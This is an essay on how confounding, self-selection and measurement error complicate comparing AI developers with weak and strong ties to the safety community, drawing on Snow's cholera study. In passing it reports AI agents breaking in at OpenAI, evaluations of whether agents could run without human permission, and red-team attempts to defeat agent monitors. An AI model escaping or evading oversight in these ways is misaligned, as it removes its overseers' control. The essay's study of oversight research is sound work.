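# Confounds in comparing AI developers with weak and strong ties to the safety community

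## The argument that weakly tied developers are a natural experiment

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI models. Many test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping their operators' control. Much of the early work on these tests came from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, funders and company staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

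Some AI developers have strong ties to the safety community through founders, staff, funding, advisers or outside evaluators. Others have few, and ties can grow or fade over time. This contrast suggests a way to find out whether the community has mattered, by checking how much the weakly tied developers test for dangerous capabilities. If they test anyway, the industry apparently did not need the community. If they test less than developers with strong ties, the community's influence was apparently real.

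Anyone who reasons this way treats the weakly tied developers as a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances assign a treatment almost at random, so that simply comparing the groups shows its effect. Here the treatment is ties to the safety community and the outcome is testing. The argument has four premises, and the two conclusions depend on them in different ways.

### Dangerous capability tests and safety frameworks

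*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure how far a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure how inclined it is to do so. Extreme harm here means roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political upheaval. The paper lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model copying itself elsewhere and paying for its own computers). It notes that very few evaluations in May 2023 deliberately targeted risks on this scale. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drafted this agenda with researchers at nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is an example of strong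 ties in practice.

The tests vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. The company ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also checked how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and scored its answers to a public set of laboratory questions.

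A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, laid out the idea under an earlier name in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, on its account, has five parts:

- limits, meaning the test results that would make further scaling unsafe
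- protections, the current safeguards and what they can handle
- evaluation, the procedure for catching warning signs promptly
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word

In METR's worked example, tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through building a biological weapon. The developer must then ensure that no user can get this help from the model and that no thief can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it cannot prevent users from getting this help, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, describes this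 as an "if-then" structure. The structure is attractive because a company can agree to the precautions without first agreeing on how likely the dangerous capability is to emerge.

METR wrote that such policies are meant to appeal both to people who fear AI enough to want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. The second group loses nothing if the tests keep finding no danger.

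### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR published an explanation of the idea a week later. METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, for help with framing. The Frontier Model Forum, which has no obvious reason to favor METR, traces these frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023. Few dispute that the idea began close to the safety community, but it is still an open question why other developers adopted it.

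Governments got involved almost at once. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed British support for the approach and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published a framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind published one next.

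In May 2024, at a second summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Those without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies joined later. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include several that are not usually associated with AI safety, such as IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the Gulf, and Zhipu.ai from China.

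By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a framework. Three were the pioneers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other nine, the late adopters, were Magic (a coding start-up), Naver (a South Korean internet company), Meta, G42 (an Emirati technology group), Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA (the dominant maker of AI chips). None of the five signatories just named was on METR's list, so a developer could sign without publishing a framework.

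Two later developments complicate comparisons between developers, so any comparison needs to state its date. First, new laws increasingly write the frameworks into reporting requirements, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Second, the frameworks keep changing. METR's index of the texts, *Published company policies*, shows Anthropic moving from version 1.0 in 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

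### John Snow's two water companies

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment broadly, as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different levels of an exposure. Other methodologists reserve the term for cases where the division is as good as random. Craig and colleagues place that stricter standard at one end of a spectrum, but they also want the groups to be otherwise similar, and they emphasize how people came to be exposed. Without an account of that process, a researcher has only an ordinary observational comparison.

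The classic natural experiment meets even the strict standard fairly well. In the 1850s two companies piped water to much of south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had also drawn from the middle of the city, but between the cholera epidemics of 1849 and 1853 it moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, above the tide and the sewage. When cholera returned in 1854, the physician John Snow investigated which company supplied each house where someone died. He published the full results in *Cholera and the Water Supply* (1856).

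The comparison was so good because the companies had once competed street by street. The pipes of both ran down the same roads and into nearly all the courts and alleys, and a house often had a different supplier from its neighbours. Both companies served rich and poor. The owner or occupier at the time of the competition had picked the company, and many of the people drinking the water in 1854 did not know which company supplied it. Households had not sorted themselves by their risk of cholera. Snow also had a baseline from 1849, before Lambeth moved its intake, when the districts it partly supplied had suffered rather more than those that depended wholly on its rival.

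Deaths per 10,000 people ran as follows.

| Weeks of the 1854 epidemic | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 to 7 | 36.7 | 4.8 | 8 to 1 |
| 8 to 17 | 91.6 | 18.0 | 5 to 1 |
| Whole epidemic | 160 | 27 | 6 to 1 |

The bottom row exceeds the sum of the others because in that row Snow also divided up the deaths whose water supply nobody had established. Coleman (2024) reanalyzed the evidence with current methods in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* and upheld Snow's conclusion that water was the main cause.

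Three terms from this kind of work recur below. A counterfactual is what would have happened if the treatment had been different. When Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, researchers used trends in England, which had no such policy, to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without it. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. If one London water company had supplied only the slums, poverty would have affected both which water people drank and how likely they were to die, and the death rates would have combined the effects of poverty and water. A mediator is a step on the path from treatment to outcome. The Scottish minimum price was meant to save lives by getting people to drink less, so comparing only people who drank the same amount would remove the effect being studied.

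Mediators and confounders are easy to mix up when comparing developers, because the same fact about a company can be either, depending on what came first. If ties lead a company to hire a large testing team, the team is a mediator, and comparing only companies with equally large teams would hide part of the community's influence. If the company already had the team, and its members then befriended safety researchers, the team is a confounder, and the comparison should hold team size constant.

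### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument from weakly tied developers assumes that:

1. Observers can identify the weakly tied developers, and the safety community had little influence on them.
2. Weakly tied developers otherwise resemble strongly tied ones in whatever drives testing.
3. One developer's ties do not affect another developer's testing.
4. Observers can measure testing in the same way at every developer.

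Snow could work out which company supplied a house, though it was laborious. He asked for the receipt for the water rate, and where that failed he tested the water for salt. A gallon from Southwark and Vauxhall contained nearly forty grains, against less than one from Lambeth. There is no comparable test for a developer's ties to the safety community. Having weak ties also doesn't guarantee that a developer has felt little influence. METR offers example frameworks on its website and helps any developer that asks. A company with no safety researchers on its staff could copy an example and appear to outsiders to have thought of testing independently.

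Resemblance matters because the raw gap between the two groups is really a sum:

*gap = (testing by strongly tied developers − what those same developers would do with weak ties) + (what those same developers would do with weak ties − testing by weakly tied developers)*

The part in the first brackets is the effect of ties, and the rest is confounding. Suppose strongly tied developers test for six dangerous capabilities on average and weakly tied ones test for two, a gap of four. If the strongly tied group would have tested for five even with weak ties, perhaps because it builds more capable models, then ties account for only one of the four. But nobody observes how many it would have tested for with weak ties. In south London, which pipes supplied a house was close to random, which justified treating the second part as roughly zero. Developers' ties were not random, because founders chose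 whom to hire and whose money to take. Those choices probably correlated with their views on risk, whether they release their weights openly, how advanced their models are and where they are based.

The sample is also too small. Snow's study covered about 440,000 people, enough for chance differences between households to average out. With twelve developers, such differences would not average out even if ties had been assigned at random.

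Snow's table shows the risk in assuming that developers do not affect one another. The ratio between the companies fell from about thirteen to about five as the epidemic went on, and Snow remarked that the influence of the water supply weakened with time. The water had not changed, but cholera also passes from person to person, so once Southwark and Vauxhall customers fell ill in large numbers, Lambeth customers caught it from them. Less careful record-keeping in the last ten weeks, when district registrars took over the inquiry, may explain some of the decline, though the ratio had already dropped to about eight while Snow was doing the work himself. The equivalent among AI developers is spillover, influence that reaches a company through rivals, governments or published work, and METR and Anthropic were both openly hoping for it.

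A second inquiry into the same epidemic measured a much smaller difference between the water companies, 125 deaths per 10,000 against 37. Snow blamed the method, because officials had matched lists of houses to lists of deaths long after the event, in streets where the houses had irregular numbers or none. Since most deaths were among Southwark and Vauxhall customers, most mistakes attributed one of that company's deaths to the other, which narrowed the gap.

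With developers, the error could easily go in the opposite direction. Outsiders mostly see documents, and a company close to the safety community probably publishes more of what it does, which would make the gap in testing look larger than it is. The documents also differ in what they cover. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in Cohere's. Cohere's framework covers malicious code, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR does not list biological weapons among its risks. Whether Cohere "tests for dangerous capabilities" therefore depends on whose definition one uses.

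### Two opposite conclusions

A sceptic would conclude that the safety community was not needed, because weakly tied developers test their models anyway. Commercial motives make this plausible. A company whose model helps someone steal from the company's customers loses business and risks lawsuits, whether or not its founders worry about human extinction.

This is a claim about the whole industry, and it depends on the premises about influence and about developers not affecting one another. If a late adopter tests because Anthropic did, or because its government asked it to sign a commitment in Seoul, then its testing is no evidence of what would have happened without the safety community. It may even be evidence that the community succeeded, since METR designed the policies to win over companies that did not share its fears. Resemblance between the two groups of developers matters less here.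 A difference weakens the argument only if weakly tied developers had extra reasons to test, such as a government customer who insists on it. If they had fewer other reasons and tested anyway, the sceptic's case is stronger. The sceptic also needs the tests to be real, though they don't have to match the pioneers' tests in every detail.

The opposite conclusion is that weakly tied developers test less, so ties matter. Spillover is a smaller threat to this conclusion, because influence that reaches the weakly tied group usually narrows the gap, and any gap that remains then understates the effect of a developer's own ties. The exception is a company that tests less because it relies on its rivals' testing. The two groups must also resemble each other in other respects, because any other difference between them could produce the same gap. Comparable measurement is almost as important, because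 a difference in disclosure can be mistaken for a difference in testing.

So the two sides face different objections, and refuting one does not establish the other. Both could be right, since ties could make a developer test more thoroughly even if commercial pressure alone would have made every developer test somewhat.

### Whether, when and how well

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions about influence as one: whether developers tested at all, when they tested, and how well they did it.

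Suppose that without a safety community, companies would have begun testing in 2026, after customers complained about AI-assisted break-ins, instead of in 2023. The community would then have made no lasting difference to whether companies test, but it would have brought testing forward by three years. Without it, developers would have spent those years releasing one generation of models after another without knowing what the models could do. Even if a sceptic shows that testing was bound to come, the community may still have affected when it began.

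It is harder for outsiders to see how well a developer tests its models. A developer that asks its model for a weapon recipe, records a refusal and stops there has learned little about what the model could do for someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. A serious test tries to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Nine covered how often or at what stage to test, and eight set conditions for halting development.

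The evidence is weakest on whether a developer adopts a safety framework at all. METR's list includes only developers that have published a framework, so within that group only the timing and quality vary. Studying adoption would require looking at developers that never published one, including the Seoul signatories missing from the list, but the lack of a public document does not prove that a company ran no tests.

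## Measuring the strength of a developer's ties to the safety community

Researchers have to infer an AI developer's ties to the safety community from signatures, job changes, joint papers and announcements, because no public register records them. This evidence is patchy, and some of it reflects ties that ended long ago.

A usable measure of ties has to be graded, because ties range from an occasional adviser to a research team full of people from safety nonprofits. It should also record when each tie existed, because ties change. Researchers should fix the coding rules before they look at how much each developer tests, since someone who already knows that a company tests heavily will tend to find ties there. Finally, the measure must not include testing itself. If a dangerous capability test counts as evidence of ties, ties and testing will be correlated whether or not the community had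 any influence.

### Public statements

Signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are the easiest evidence to collect. The statement, a single sentence from May 2023, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time that no Meta executive had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

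A signature shows that a company's leaders publicly accept the safety community's main worry, but people can share that worry without any link to the community. In 2014, Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. Yet the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), signed a much stronger statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Z.ai still has not published a safety framework.

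A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so a lack of statements from DeepSeek is weak evidence of what its researchers think.

Signatures also stay on the list after the signers leave their company. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu are listed as co-founders of xAI, but The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* reports that Babuschkin left in August 2025 and started an AI safety fund, and that Wu left in early 2026. It is also unclear when they signed. Musk launched xAI two months after the statement came out, so either they signed late or someone updated their job titles.

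### Staff, advisers and money

Staff from the safety community are probably a more important tie than signatures, because they may be present when a company decides what to test. They also have bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees say they helped push the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. But Curi's sources said executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so the employees may be overstating their influence.

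Companies rarely publish where their employees used to work. Researchers can piece together moves from professional profiles and announcements, but a simple count of them can mislead. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had hired Devin Kim, an early xAI employee, to lead it (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). The hire looks like a link between the two organizations, but nine days later Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on Kim's lawsuit against xAI.

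Departures are even harder to interpret, and several occurred in 2026 at the developers with the strongest ties. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI then fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

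Each of these departures weakens a tie. But a company can only lose safety researchers if it employs some, so counting departures would make Anthropic's ties look weaker than those of a company that never hired any. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs, which suggests that Anthropic still has many such ties. A better indicator would be the share of current research staff who came from safety organizations, counted on the same date each year. Employee petitions are a rough substitute. According to Curi, more than 1,000 people backed a 2026 petition that called for "pacing the frontier". Dividing each company's signatures by its headcount would place the companies on a scale at a known date, though the result would also partly reflect how safe employees feel about signing.

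Formal advisers are easy to identify, but their titles don't show how much influence they have. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. He still held the post in April 2025, for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a speaker page from a Singapore conference. Fortune (2024) reported that he had taken a similar role at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, for $12 a year. These reports don't show how often either company asked for his advice or took it. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, so he may have had some effect.

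Money can flow in either direction between developers and the safety community. A safety-minded investor may gain a say in a young company, but the terms are often private and the investor's share shrinks as others invest. Payments from developers to outside safety researchers are better documented. The Future of Life Institute lists a $7.5 million commitment from OpenAI and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and it found no grant program at Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. These amounts partly reflect how rich a company is. They also leave out important relationships that involve no payment. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

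### Joint papers and survey answers

Joint papers have publication dates, and researchers have good methods for studying them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see whether AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and unfairness. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

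The same method could show how often a developer's staff co-author papers with people at safety nonprofits, but it would have similar weaknesses. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and much safety research appears only as preprints. They also dropped authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total. In their data, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. If a developer's links are that concentrated, one researcher changing jobs could create or erase its apparent tie.

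A low count of outside co-authors may not mean much either, because it may just be typical of companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academic and company researchers publish together far less often than they would if authors paired up at random.

A researcher also has to decide who belongs to the safety community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its safety papers from a list of organizations that includes METR and Redwood Research, but also Meta and Google Research. If the researcher used that list to measure ties, a paper written by two Meta employees would count as a tie between Meta and the safety community.

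Counting each developer's own safety papers avoids the problem of mapping co-authors. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. But its count includes papers on dangerous capability evaluations, which are part of the outcome being compared.

The institute also sends developers a survey about their safety practices, and answering it is a small tie. In 2026 five of nine companies replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. That change is informative, but Z.ai cooperated with a safety nonprofit by replying and still earned an F for risk assessment. The institute also counts a reply toward a company's information-sharing grade and uses the answers as evidence for other grades. A study that uses survey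 replies to measure ties therefore shouldn't use the institute's overall grades to measure testing.

### Why hiring an outside evaluator does not count

METR says it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. This work can involve close cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR then judged whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

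Meta's and Amazon's partnerships consist largely of dangerous capability testing, which is the outcome being compared. Scoring the two companies as closely tied because of these partnerships would therefore mix the outcome into the measure of ties.

A developer's tie score and testing score can be correlated simply because both count the same practice. Suppose the tie score gives one point for employing safety researchers and one for hiring an outside evaluator, while the testing score gives one point for in-house tests and one for hiring an outside evaluator. Even if the three practices are unrelated and vary equally across developers, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5 because they share one of their two items. The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grade would overlap with a tie score like this one, since three of the grade's six indicators concern outside scrutiny.

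Hiring an evaluator such as METR may also be a mediator, since safety researchers on staff may persuade managers to do it.

METR's list is also an incomplete record of contact, and it gives no dates. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the name of a developer whose unreleased model METR is studying can be secret even from most of its staff. Companies could withdraw from the risk report without the public knowing, at any point before they approved what METR disclosed about them. Very different relationships also look the same on the list. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents, which is much more than a trial evaluation. Outsiders also overlook public evidence. A reader of the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* pointed to Google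 DeepMind's account of its outside testers, on page 71 of a technical report, and the post's author apologized.

An outside evaluator does not have to come from the safety community. In 2026 the US Commerce Department's AI testing center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. xAI gained this outside evaluator in the same year that it stopped answering the survey.

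### Eight developers, coded twice

A rough measure that leaves out evaluators and surveys can still sort some developers. The version below gives one point if a current founder or senior executive signed the 2023 statement. It gives a second point for a personal link to a safety nonprofit or training program, which can be a current adviser, a joint paper by someone now at the company, or staff who mentor trainee safety researchers. The last two columns show what the measure leaves out.

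| Developer | Ties in 2023 | Ties in 2026 | On METR's partner list | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | Yes | Not in the index |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The three pioneers score 2 in both years. In 2023 their staff and nonprofit researchers together wrote an evaluation agenda (Shevlane et al.), which is a paper about testing, not a test. In 2026 their staff mentor trainees at MATS, a program for new safety researchers. The scale is too coarse to reflect the resignations at Anthropic or the firings at OpenAI.

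xAI changes most. In 2023 it had two co-founders who had signed the statement and a prominent safety adviser. By 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had gone, as reported in Gizmodo's *xAI Has Now Shed All 11 of Its Non-Elon Musk Founders*. They included Jimmy Ba, who had led the company's research and safety work, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is one anonymous person's view, but it fits the institute's findings. If Hendrycks still advises xAI, its score is 1.

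Meta's score, by contrast, rises from 0. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote a paper on superintelligence with Hendrycks while running Scale AI, before he joined Meta in 2025. It is debatable whether a new executive's former co-author counts as a tie for Meta, and a stricter coder would leave the score at 0.

Amazon's score of zero is based on little evidence. Counting METR partnerships would raise Amazon's score and place Meta firmly among the closely tied developers. Mistral's zero is better supported than DeepSeek's, since its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". The indicators for DeepSeek come mostly from American and British organizations and would miss links to safety researchers in China.

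The first premise holds up for companies at the extremes, such as Anthropic and Mistral. It is much weaker for Meta, Amazon and xAI, which are all late adopters and therefore the companies whose testing the natural experiment is supposed to explain.

### How a few errors change the result

Suppose strongly tied developers really do test more, and a coder puts some companies in the wrong group by accident. If *a* is the share of the "strong" group that in fact has weak ties, and *b* is the share of the "weak" group that in fact has strong ties, then on average

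*measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap*

If four strongly tied developers each test for six dangerous capabilities and four weakly tied ones each test for two, the true gap between the group averages is four. Putting one developer from each group in the wrong group changes the averages to five and three, so the measured gap falls to two. With two from each group misplaced, the gap disappears, and with three it becomes minus two. These errors have a large effect because there are only eight developers. In a study of thousands of people, a few errors would barely matter.

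Errors can also create a gap where there is none. Suppose each group has two developers that test for six capabilities and two that test for only two, so ties make no difference. A coder who knows the results might decide that a developer in the weak group that tests for six must have hidden ties, and that one in the strong group that tests for two has only superficial ties. Swapping them raises the strong group's average to five and lowers the weak group's to three. The coding rules therefore have to be set before the coder sees the results.

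For example, the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades are C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D− for xAI, and F for Mistral and DeepSeek. On the institute's scale, these grades are worth 2.3, 1.3, 0.7 and 0 points. Amazon has no grade. Using the 2023 ties, developers with a ties score above zero average about 1.5 points more than the rest. Using the 2026 ties, the gap is 1.8 points. The two gaps are similar only because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in the same group both times.

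Without the pioneers, the gap is 0.3 points using ties as of 2023 and 1.1 points using ties as of 2026. If the comparison is also limited to developers that have published a safety framework, only Meta and xAI remain. The more closely tied of the two is 0.6 points behind using the 2023 ties and 0.6 points ahead using the 2026 ties. Two companies are too few to support a general conclusion, but the reversal shows that the direction of the result can depend on the year in which ties are measured.

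The year in which to measure a developer's ties depends on the outcome being studied. xAI published its draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August, when at least one co-founder who had signed the statement was still at the company. A study of why xAI adopted a framework should therefore count it as closely tied, but a study of how well xAI tested its models in mid-2026 should count it as weakly tied unless its earlier staff's habits persisted after they left.

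## Founders' beliefs and self-selection into ties

Developers choose their ties to the safety community, so the comparison would be unfair even with a perfect record of those ties. A founder who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has good reason to hire safety researchers and ask nonprofits for advice, but would probably test for dangerous capabilities even without their help. A founder who dismisses the danger has little reason to form ties or to run the tests. Statisticians call it self-selection when the members of a study sort themselves into groups for reasons that also affect the outcome.

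Founders' beliefs about AI risk affect both their ties to the safety community and how much they test their models. Worried founders seek out people who share their worry, and they also test more because they want to know what their models can do. Whether the ties themselves affect testing is disputed, but strongly tied developers will test more even if the ties have no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 have founders who worry about AI's dangers. Those 50 each test for six dangerous capabilities and the other 50 each test for two, regardless of their ties, so ties have no effect on testing. Forty of the developers with worried founders form strong ties, but only ten of the others do. The strongly tied developers therefore test for 5.2 capabilities on average and the weakly tied ones for 2.8, a gap of 2.4 that comes entirely from founders' beliefs.

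Comparing only founders with the same belief would remove the gap, but researchers can observe only what founders say, which may differ from what they believe. If one founder in five says the opposite of what they think, comparing founders who say the same thing still leaves a gap of about 1.8. Statements could easily be that unreliable. The Future of Life Institute records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators to license AI developers in 2023 but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or his company's interests may have changed.

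### Similarity or influence

Researchers who study friendship have the same problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate it with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him. But a shared taste for thrills may have led both of them to jump, and also to the love of roller coasters that made them friends. The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily.

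Applied to a safety nonprofit and a developer with ties to it, their argument has three steps:

1. The nonprofit's early work on testing is a clue to what its staff believe about AI risk.
2. Since ties tend to form between people who think alike, the staff's beliefs are a clue to what the developer's founder believes.
3. The founder's beliefs affect how much the developer tests later.

The nonprofit's earlier work therefore predicts the developer's later testing even if the nonprofit never influenced anyone. Controlling for how much the developer tested before, or for other recorded traits, does not solve the problem, because the hidden belief still connects the nonprofit's work to the developer's testing. Adding a third organization or assuming that all the relationships are linear does not help either.

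Even if developers' testing follows the nonprofits' work more closely than the reverse, that doesn't establish that the nonprofits influenced the developers. Some researchers hoped to detect influence from the direction of a friendship. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse. But Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of a network of 400 people who had no influence on each other, and in about 77% of them the statistics still leaned in the direction expected from real influence.

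The solution is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either ties or behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes this as generally impossible unless researchers have a lot of control over data collection and can gather very rich data. The small number of AI developers helps here, because a historian could study a dozen founders more closely than anyone could study millions of friends.

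Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how much similarity between friends can inflate estimates of influence in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for five months after Yahoo launched a mobile service in 2007. Early on, people with at least one friend who had adopted the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen people without such a friend. When the researchers matched people on 46 characteristics, including age, phone and the pages they read, the ratio fell to about three. For people with four or more such friends, the estimate without matching was seven times the matched one.

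Similarity explained just over half of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend. Influence could explain at most the other 49.8%, because friends may also have been alike in ways that Yahoo did not record. Similarity also explained much of why friends tended to adopt within a day or two of each other.

These ratios don't carry over to AI developers, because adopting a free phone service differs too much from setting up a testing program. But ignoring similarity exaggerated estimates of influence most in the early weeks, because the first adopters were unusually alike. The first adopters of safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were also alike in that their leaders had all publicly accepted that AI might cause human extinction. Their early testing is therefore weak evidence that ties influenced them.

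Shalizi and Thomas also show how a sceptic of social influence could mistake its effects for those of people's traits. In another simulation, people of two types mostly befriended their own type, made a choice at random, and then repeatedly copied their friends. After a while one choice became more common among one type, although type had no effect on anyone's choice. Worried founders may likewise test more because they know and copy each other, not because worry itself leads to testing.

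### Whether leaders' values change company policy

Founders' beliefs can explain the gap only if they change what companies do. The best evidence comes from research on American executives' politics and corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for the public good beyond their business interests. In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) inferred the politics of 249 chief executives from their donations in the ten years before they took the job. Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility than those with conservative ones, and the link was stronger when the chief executive had more power.

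Because the study uses earlier donations, running the company cannot have shaped the measured beliefs. A study of AI founders should also use what they said before they started their companies. The design's weakness is that a board that already wants to spend more on social causes may choose a liberal chief executive. Cheng, Huang and colleagues partly address this by comparing the same companies before and after a change of chief executive. They find that how cautiously a company does its accounts shifts with the chief executive's politics, although the board may have wanted that shift too. This objection applies less to founders, since no board picked them.

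*Politics and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2012) found that companies with Democratic founders, chief executives and directors scored higher on social responsibility than those with Republican ones. It estimates that Democratic-leaning companies spent about $20 million a year more on social responsibility, or roughly 10% of net income. A later study of 751 chief executives, *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), also links liberal leaders to more responsible conduct, but some other studies find no such link.

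Employees' beliefs also matter. *Red, blue, and purple firms* finds that political donations by employees of Fortune 500 companies predict advances in social responsibility, especially where such efforts are rare in the industry and the company depends on skilled staff. Both conditions applied to AI developers in 2023. But safety-minded staff are themselves a tie to the community, so this finding supports the claim that ties affect testing as much as the claim that beliefs do.

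All of this evidence concerns American party politics, which may be a poor guide to beliefs about AI. *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), a summary by the researchers on Social Science Space, reports that liberal chief executives kept up social responsibility when their companies performed badly, while conservatives were "fair weather supporters" who cut it. This suggests a way to check founders' beliefs about AI, since a founder who truly fears catastrophe should likewise keep up safety testing when money is short or rivals pull ahead.

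### Elon Musk's fears and xAI's practice

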